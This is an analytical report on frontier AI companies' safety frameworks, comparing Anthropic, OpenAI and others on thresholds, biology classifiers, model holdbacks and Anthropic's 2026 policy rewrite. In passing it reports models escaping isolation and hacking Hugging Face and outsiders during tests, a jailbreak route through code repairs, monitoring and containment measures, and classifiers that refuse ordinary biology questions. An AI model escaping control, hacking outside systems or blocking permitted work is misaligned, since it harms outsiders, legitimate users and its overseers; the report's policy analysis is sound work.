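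When OpenAI's staff start using a model at work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The sandbox no longer protects much, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers and on monitoring everything the model does. Before public release, OpenAI adds wider safety tests, including third-party tests for its most capable models. After release, it investigates suspicious users across several accounts.

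Little of this resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, which focused mainly on theft and misuse. Much of OpenAI's new document is about a model escaping by itself. 日本時事新聞 traces the change to July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore had a more pressing reason to write these rules than a competitor's example.

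Chinese news outlets described the document differently. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) called it a new framework for a model's whole life cycle and reported that OpenAI would pause training or delay release if a model missed its standards. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* called it a statement of safety policy. The document did not replace OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described that framework as the foundation of its approach. The GPT-6.2 safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still sorts models by the framework's High and Critical thresholds.

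More changes are likely. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The next month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. It admits that such arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

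The document has a weakness that Anthropic's design avoids. OpenAI's stages describe what the company does now, and it can improve or relax those controls without crossing any line that a reader could identify. With Anthropic's capability thresholds, outsiders know in advance what would make the company do more. The two designs work best together, and OpenAI currently has both.

### Does the content thin out among later adopters?

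METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Sorting its findings by company gives the following totals.

| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 | None |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; testing for full capability |
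| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; testing for full capability; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of weights; conditions for halting development; testing for full capability |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; testing for full capability; timing of tests |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment and development; testing for full capability; timing of tests |

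The first three adopters' policies contain all nine elements, while the later nine average 6.9, so the later policies are somewhat less complete. But timing explains only part of the difference, since Meta, Microsoft and G42 adopted theirs late and still included all nine. Cohere and NVIDIA concentrate on dangers in particular fields instead of catastrophe alone, and a company that doesn't build the most capable models has less need for a rule on halting their development. That reason doesn't apply to xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI.

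Companies most often leave out the commitments most likely to delay a product or reveal an unwelcome result. All twelve companies promise protections at deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. But only five of the nine later adopters say when they would halt development, and only four commit to testing that brings out a model's full capability.

METR's count records only whether an element is present, so a weak statement counts as much as a strict one. xAI, for example, gets credit for thresholds that it says it "may utilize". NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, but they depend on a broad judgement of risk, including a model's intended use, rather than on a capability threshold.

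Meta's framework is complete as a text but narrow in scope. It covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, leaving out the danger that a model might escape human control. It is quite detailed on the risks it does cover. For example, one biological scenario is a small group of people with low or moderate skills who can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

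Meta sets its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If "uniquely" means compared with what other companies' models already offer, each dangerous model a rival releases makes Meta's threshold harder to reach. The wording would then loosen Meta's commitments as a competitor clause would, but without Meta having to invoke it.

Microsoft grades its models as low, medium, high or critical, the same scale as OpenAI's first framework. For weapons, a model is rated high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who is building a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with few skills. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" differ by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". These labels are arbitrary enough that the matches are good evidence of borrowing. They suggest that Microsoft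 and Amazon drew more on the second and third frameworks, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, than on Anthropic's. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to use OpenAI's scale, since it used OpenAI's models. If Anthropic influenced Microsoft and Amazon, it probably did so indirectly, through OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Shallow imitation or independent judgement?

A company that copied only the form should be more lenient than the original wherever strictness costs money, and never stricter. A company that thought the problem through itself should be stricter in some places and more lenient in others, and should be able to explain why.

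By this standard, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exercised judgement. OpenAI scored dangers separately from the start, used 2021 as its fixed baseline for comparison, and later wrote rules for containing models during research. Google DeepMind addressed manipulation and misalignment. Both made weaker commitments than Anthropic in other areas, most clearly Google DeepMind on stopping. xAI comes much closer to shallow imitation, because its framework has the expected headings but few of the burdensome commitments. Microsoft and Meta fall somewhere between, with promises specific enough that outsiders could at least tell if the companies broke them.

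The skeptical reading is still partly right about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Independent judgement doesn't guarantee a good policy, and both companies used theirs to add exceptions that suited them. A company can also think carefully about how to keep its options open. This comparison also doesn't show that Anthropic's text caused the good parts of either policy.

OpenAI may have learned one costly rule from Anthropic. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and a year later OpenAI wrote that it, too, had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The rule makes a company pay for protection that may turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI could easily have reached it independently, though, because both companies had found that their tests can't establish that a model is dangerous.

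Anthropic may also have taken ideas from its rivals. Its 2023 policy called for testing whether models could copy themselves, while Google DeepMind's first framework also treated automated AI research as a danger. By May 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI had tracked cyberattacks as a separate category since 2023, and Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a danger that might need stronger safeguards. Neither case proves that Anthropic copied its rivals, for the same reasons that its own claims of influence are hard to prove.

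Anthropic has acknowledged a rival's earlier work at least once. In November 2026 Amodei proposed requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier developer starts training a new model or using one internally. According to InfoQ, he noted in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI had been assessing those risks since the summer.

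## Did companies act on their frameworks when it cost them?

A safety framework requires little of a company until one of its models comes near a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached that point in biology in 2025. In May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as "High" in biology under its own framework. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating.

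### The biology safeguards of 2025

Neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need the extra protection. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. It had also decided after its previous launch to protect its next top model in any case, to practise before the safeguards became necessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model introduced in the same report, stayed at ASL-2.

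OpenAI reasoned in much the same way. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been very close to the threshold, and it thought that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if each looked minor.

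The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts each spent a few hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but they also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

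Anthropic's main safeguard was its classifiers. Staff sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, relevant to weapons but possibly permissible, and clearly fine. They then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models on them to tell harmful requests and answers from acceptable ones. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower programs looked for anything the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. When it learned of a jailbreak, it could generate many variations and retrain the classifiers on them, which it aimed to do within days or weeks.

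OpenAI trained its model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions for biology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. It then added a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to check whether the answers in them were safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological weapons and warned that it might report extreme cases to the police.

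These safeguards made both products worse for some honest users. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Anthropic also expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, and OpenAI was building a similar programme.

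Both companies still released their products, but their frameworks required them to build safeguards first, and the argument for releasing a model came to depend on those safeguards working. OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attack its safeguards with access to its internal policy and the monitor's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI fixed all seven before release but acknowledged that others might remain.

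### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

The announcements of May and July look like a leader and a follower, but the wider sequence is less tidy.

| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Publishes its classifier method | |
| April | | Releases o3 and o4-mini, rated below High, with a monitor for biological and chemical threats |
| May | Activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | |
| June | | Says it expects coming models to reach High |
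| July | | Treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| August | | Treats gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, as High |

OpenAI judged in April that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold, so its framework did not yet require the full safeguards, but it monitored the models anyway. According to CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor detected prompts about dangerous materials and instructed the models to withhold advice. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that this was an early version of its plan for High models and that it had used the experience to improve the system.

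OpenAI's o3 monitor came a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so OpenAI can't have begun this work in response to the activation. It could have learned from the classifier research that Anthropic published in January. But OpenAI's two-stage design was different, and three months is not long to adapt a competitor's research and build it into a product.

Both companies also consulted SecureBio, and Anthropic discussed the threat with a wider set of experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Both concluded that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so they concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks instead of trying to block every dangerous fact. Two companies with similar models and shared advisers could easily arrive at similar safeguards at about the same time.

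Anthropic's example better explains OpenAI's decision to act without proof, which came about two months after Anthropic's. Still, OpenAI's June post attributed the coming change to the growing ability of its models and did not mention Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) noted Anthropic's step in reporting OpenAI's warning. Rising capability probably accounts for most of what OpenAI did, and Anthropic's example may have made the precaution easier to justify inside the company.

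OpenAI continued to apply its High rating. It treated its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High in biology, and in August 2026 it treated new releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It is harder to say whether Google DeepMind or others did the same, since Anthropic never named the other companies it credited with bioweapons classifiers.

### Holding back whole models

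*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were exceptionally good at cyberattacks, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said that Anthropic released the models once it had stronger safeguards, and that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

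| Product | What the company withheld | For how long | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with biological weapons, and some harmless answers | From May 2025 | Moderate extra computing, some frustrated users |
| ChatGPT agent | Help with biological weapons, and detailed answers on sensitive biology | From July 2025 | Two layers of monitoring, some frustrated users |
| Mythos-class models | The whole model, except from chosen partners | February to June 2026 | Part of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate |

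If Amodei's estimate is right, restricting Mythos was the biggest sacrifice of the three. He gave no figure for lost revenue, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed how much of its lead the company gave up. He also claimed that many companies used the time to secure their systems. By October, Anthropic was warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software, so they did not have long.

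It is also unclear how much the RSP influenced the decision. The version in force until late February had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, and Amodei did not cite the policy when he explained the decision. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent attacks whatever its framework required. This would be to its credit, but a rival could copy the whole RSP without adopting that judgement.

Other companies also slowed their work over safety concerns. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling after its own security incidents and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company could see the danger without Anthropic's example. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had not demanded the same of its rivals.

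In June 2026 Anthropic took another model, Fable 5, offline under pressure from the Trump administration over a supposed jailbreak. Fable refused to hack a server, but it would repair weaknesses in code that a user supplied, and the user could work out from the repair how to attack the original. The newsletter *AI #173* argued that Anthropic could not fix this without removing much of the model's ability to write secure code. The withdrawal was costly, but it was not voluntary restraint because it followed government pressure.

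### Promises and failures

Anthropic has not always kept its own promises. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it announced that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, although it had not finished working out what those would be. In February 2026 it wrote that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

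In its defense, Anthropic never determined that Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model, and it had rewritten the policy since 2023. But these facts show how a company can escape a burdensome promise without openly breaking it. It never has to say that the condition for the promise has been met if its tests are inconclusive, and it can change the promise beforehand if it controls the text.

The hacking incidents of 2026 also showed that a company could meet all the early frameworks' requirements on misuse and theft and still harm outsiders before it released anything. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Claude hacked outsiders in tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

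Outsiders have trouble judging how often companies fall short of their frameworks, because the companies run most of the tests and write the reports themselves. The British testers' work on ChatGPT agent revealed more than the Future of Life Institute's survey because the testers could try to break the safeguards. But they tested only part of what one company, OpenAI, had promised, and could not tell whether it was keeping the rest of its promises.

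### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged Anthropic's whole record in October 2026. The dispute began when a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress was leaked. On 19 October Calvin wrote that the company's response to critics of the bill had not addressed the central issue. He listed nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was as cautious as it claimed, and thezvi reproduced them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

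Four of Calvin's points were about speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up its research, and had reported that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more were about its commitments. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to slow or stop, and it had written a separate, weaker framework to satisfy regulators that had no binding rules on how it used models internally.

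The last three were about what Anthropic told the public and politicians. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that Claude's hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that claim. After the White House reached an accord with AI companies, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Finally, the draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

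Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions from the past year that he said had been very costly to Anthropic and good for safety. Besides the biology safeguards and the Mythos restriction, he cited:

- its support for California's SB 53, which it had wanted to be stronger;
- his June essay calling for governments to have the power to block model releases;
- its public dispute with the US Department of War in February 2026;
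- its support for limits on chip exports to China;
- its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries;
- its long public reports on the risks of its models;
- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list. He called the first four of Calvin's points ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier AI development, and said the two policy changes were necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

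Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money or political goodwill. It is weaker evidence that the company acts on its safety framework, because only the biology safeguards clearly stem from a capability threshold. Most of the other items are political positions or decisions about customers. Even thezvi, who praised Amodei for answering at length, suspected that other considerations had forced several of these decisions, some in ways the public couldn't see.

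Two of these cases also count against the race to the top. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the first and still the only frontier developer to refuse sales to Chinese-controlled companies. According to thezvi, OpenAI had meanwhile stopped supporting export controls. Anthropic set a costly and highly visible example in both cases, but by these accounts its competitors didn't follow it or moved the other way. They may have disagreed that these policies made anyone safer.

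Calvin and Amodei were measuring different things. A company can sacrifice revenue for safety and still speed up the development of dangerous technology. Two weeks after the exchange, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If Amodei answers that Anthropic sets a more effective example when it leads, then almost any spending on faster models could count as spending on safety. The theory needs a limit on how much acceleration this influence justifies, and he did not offer one. He has also conceded, as thezvi pointed out in November, that a company can race to the top from second place.

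So8res (2026) takes the complaint further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He doubts that being safer than the competition can justify building a technology that might kill everyone, but he is sure that anyone who builds it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei's work on SB 53 and his call for a government veto are attempts to change those circumstances. If Calvin read the draft bill correctly, it would have made such a veto harder to use.

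### When customers prefer the less cautious company

Amodei gave the strongest evidence against his own "race to the top" theory when he defended Anthropic's biology safeguards. He wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's classifiers are, and that "competitors sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities".

The restrictions arise because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 biology conversations is an attempt to build a weapon, and that a classifier catches it but also blocks 1% of harmless conversations. It will turn away about 1,000 honest users for every attacker. Anthropic could loosen the classifier to block fewer honest users, but it would risk missing the attacker. Amodei said that months of work on the classifiers had not removed the problem.

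The safeguards that Fable 5 launched with made some users furious. In June 2026 the blogger cremieux published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, in which an anonymous biologist complained that they blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist thought that even a past interest in biology might make the model refuse everything. Customers like these have an obvious reason to try a competitor.

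If competitors do advertise this way, they are gaining customers by not following Anthropic. The one specific story Amodei tells about customers is then some evidence against a race to the top. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost. The classifiers may have become stricter since then, or Anthropic may not have counted lost sales. Rivals deciding whether to copy the safeguards would want to know which explanation is right.

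The story has the same weakness as Amodei's stories about recruiting, because he named no competitor and quoted no advertisement. Admitting that a competitor could win customers from Anthropic went against his interest, but he also had some reason to emphasise the loss, because he was trying to show how much Anthropic had sacrificed.

A competitor with a better classifier could catch just as many attackers while blocking fewer students, and customers who switched to it would be rewarding better safety work. OpenAI's plan to give vetted scientists fuller answers could also attract biologists without opening the model to everyone. But if a competitor blocks less because it lets more dangerous requests through, Anthropic's caution is sending customers to a riskier product. Someone would have to test the companies' classifiers on the same dangerous and harmless questions to tell these cases apart.

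A law requiring equally strict safeguards of every company would stop competitors from winning customers this way. The biologist on cremieux's blog feared this because, if every new model had Fable 5's original restrictions, researchers whom Anthropic had wrongly blocked would have no alternative.

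## Why did Anthropic loosen its own policy, and did rivals follow?

Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 because it had come to doubt that it could keep its old promises alone. The old policy suggested protecting a model from theft by governments if the model could strongly assist a national weapons programme or greatly speed up AI research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well cross those thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have protection ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic cited RAND, which had found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

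The old policy also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because the company might have to stop if they declared that it had.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, keep it and use the competitor clause to carry on, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk even when it added a lot.

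### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever the required safeguards are missing. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations for all developers if other developers don't.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
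|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Help skilled teams make new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protection that even well-funded teams can't reliably defeat |
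| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | A strong argument that the model won't do so |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Research into better security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour | A strong argument that neither a powerful state nor the company's own chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe |

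For known weapons, Anthropic's plan nearly matches its recommendation, because it already had the safeguards. The gap is much wider for new weapons and automated research. For both, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security at around the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves, but it doesn't promise to reach that level itself.

To make up for the weaker promises, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to meet it. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its released models and from some that only its staff use. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits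 justify the remaining risk.

If Anthropic defends a decision by pointing out that other companies' models are already dangerous, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the old policy, the same argument would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards, whereas now it can go ahead without the stronger safeguards in the first place, but has to admit that the danger is high.

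Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. But they think it could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as setting a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or requiring board approval to release especially capable models.

### The commitments about competitors

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model. It works in roughly this order:

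1. **Is the model "highly capable"?** In version 3.0, this meant that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic neither has such a model nor expects one soon, it makes no promise to delay.
2. **Is Anthropic clearly ahead?** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like this, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it can, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
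3. **Are all the relevant competitors careful?** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their protection. It will delay until it does.
4. **Has a competitor found a better safeguard?** If there is strong evidence that a rival's safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well. This applies to less capable models too, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

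The appendix leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic has no obligation to wait in that case. It also has no obligation to wait if it doesn't know how careful its competitors are, because the second and third rules require clear or strong evidence.

The third rule is especially hard to trigger. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic has five relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it is careful, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Karnofsky has defended these rules only as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, which was never meant to solve the coordination problem. He says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do.

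The fourth rule is the most useful in practice, because it commits Anthropic to learning from others. OpenAI's training safeguards of August 2026 are an example of how it might work. According to Constantin, OpenAI began checking every token (a small piece of text the model produces) for signs of dangerous behaviour, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This added about 20% to the computing cost. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this worked much better than its own monitoring, and could do the same for about the same price, it would have to try to match OpenAI. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did, since Anthropic judges both the benefit and the cost.

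Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. The first revision, version 3.1, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause. Anthropic described most of that revision as clarification. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a veto over who conducts them. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons, which a model now reaches only if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists. The original version required only significant help, so the new threshold looks harder to reach.

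Version 3.4, from July, also changed what "highly capable" means. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If one year normally brought a ninefold gain in effective compute, doubled speed would bring an 81-fold gain in the same time. Anthropic specified that steady progress doesn't count as a doubling, even if it would have slowed dramatically without help from AI. Two of the four rules apply only to highly capable models, so the definition helps determine when Anthropic has to wait.

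### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If one company stops while the others continue, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

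Suppose Anthropic could finish a dangerous model in January, a second company in April and a careless third company in June. If Anthropic paused for a year, the first such model would arrive only three months later, and the careless company would still have one by June. A pause delays the first dangerous model only until the next company catches up, so Anthropic now promises to wait only while it has a significant lead.

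The example assumes that Anthropic's pause doesn't affect how fast the others work. Karnofsky thinks it would make them faster. He says some companies not far behind would see an opportunity instead of a warning, and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire researchers. He expects that Anthropic would just look deluded if it stopped today and tried to raise the alarm. But if competition with Anthropic is part of what drives its rivals, they might slow down after it stopped, which would weaken the argument against a lone pause.

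Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would be a credible signal that Anthropic thinks the danger is serious, and could prompt the collective action the company says it needs. They say that calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying a release won't have the same effect. Karnofsky accepts that a pause could send this signal in some circumstances, but says he can't specify them well enough in advance to make a binding rule.

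Companies have since slowed down without such a rule. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had therefore paused even after dropping its promise to do so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard would at least have given outsiders a reason to ask why training was continuing.

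### Can a conditional cooperator lead?

Economists use the term "conditional cooperator" for someone who contributes to a common project only if others do. Anthropic now fits this description for its most burdensome safeguards. It will keep its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports whatever anyone else does, but it will delay a highly capable model only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

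The competitor clause had already made Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless, while under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters because two companies that each wait for the other to relax or tighten first can stay as strict or as lenient as they started indefinitely. Similarly, in Gächter and Renner's experiment, groups of students that started with low contributions tended to keep contributing little.

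A conditional cooperator can still protect itself from exploitation and reward careful rivals, but it doesn't go first. One critic of the new policy compared Anthropic's recommendations to a meat-eater preaching veganism, because Anthropic asks others to meet standards it won't promise to meet itself. The pollution experiment partly supports this criticism, since followers responded more to a leader whose restraint was costly.

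Another critic objected that Anthropic talks about cautious and incautious developers as if companies had a fixed character, when a cautious company that copies a reckless one to keep up is no longer cautious.

Karnofsky used to think companies would compete over how strict their policies looked on paper, and that stricter wording would make them behave better. He now expects companies with committed employees to do something good in practice, and their rivals to copy what they can see of it. On this view, Anthropic can loosen its policy and still lead if its Risk Reports are good enough that other companies feel they must match them. He admits that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report.

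### How binding did the old promise sound?

Many people had understood the original RSP as a promise to stop. One critic says he asked Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. He says they disputed that there had been such a promise, but told him to hold the company to the RSP. On more than a dozen occasions, according to him, employees said the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Another critic says that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment.

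Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he developed the idea with METR, and points to the competitor clause in METR's original proposal. He says he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he concedes part of the complaint and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would stop alone.

The 2023 text supports the critics, because it let other developers' conduct excuse Anthropic only in an extreme emergency. If the company had meant "unless our competitors go ahead", it could have said so in the main text. Karnofsky describes what he and METR had in mind, which may not be what Anthropic told its employees and the public. Williams and Freund also fault the company for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding.

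The critics also argue that a company hasn't really committed itself if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky says this makes the process sound much too easy, because he started pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. That delay is evidence of resistance inside Anthropic, but the resistance didn't protect outsiders who had relied on the promise, because they had no say in the change.

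Asked why Anthropic should be the first company to abandon the promise openly, Karnofsky said that such commitments weren't doing much good and that regulators ought to know companies won't stop on their own. Openly dropping the promise is more honest than leaving it in place while expecting to break it. But any rival that was staying careful to match Anthropic can now see that it no longer has to.

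### Leading from the front, and speeding everyone up

Amodei thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front. Karnofsky makes a related point by comparing a negotiated slowdown to a draw in a game. He says people take the offer of a draw more seriously from a player who is winning, because a losing player has an obvious reason to want the game to stop.

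Anthropic has to build better models to stay ahead, and these push its rivals to build better models too. Customers pay for more capable products, so rivals have an immediate commercial reason to copy Anthropic's speed, but copying its caution often costs them money, as with the biology classifiers that competitors reportedly advertise against. Rivals may therefore respond strongly to Anthropic's progress and only weakly to its safeguards, which is the core of thezvi's complaint that Anthropic has started two races.

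Nobody has measured how much an extra year of safety research or Anthropic's example reduces the chance of catastrophe, but invented numbers can show how the disagreement depends on both. Suppose each extra year of research before a dangerous model arrives cuts the chance by 10%, and Anthropic's example persuades rivals to adopt safeguards that cut it by 20%. Two years of research would cut it by 19% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so Anthropic's leadership is worthwhile if it brings the dangerous model forward by less than about two years. If its example cuts the risk by only 5%, bringing the model forward by six months cancels the benefit.

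Amodei doesn't offer an estimate. He answers that Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage this tension for six years and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also argues that authoritarian states would keep building AI if Anthropic or the United States stopped, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

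This last promise brings back the pause commitment in a looser form. The 2023 version depended on tests and thresholds that outsiders could read, but this one depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. thezvi finds no explanation for Amodei's confidence that he would notice if he were wrong, or that he would then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei said yes, he would be objecting to Anthropic pausing by itself, like a conditional cooperator. If he said no, he would be opposing a pause on its merits, and not mainly because of the danger from less careful rivals.

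Amodei would prefer that everyone slow down together. This would remove much of the tension, because Anthropic could keep its position without speeding up the field. It would also require somebody to coordinate the companies, because leading by example wouldn't be enough.

### Did rivals loosen their promises too?

Williams and Freund feared other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, especially on pausing. They hoped companies would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps instead. If rivals had been keeping their promises only to match Anthropic's, they should have weakened them soon after February 2026.

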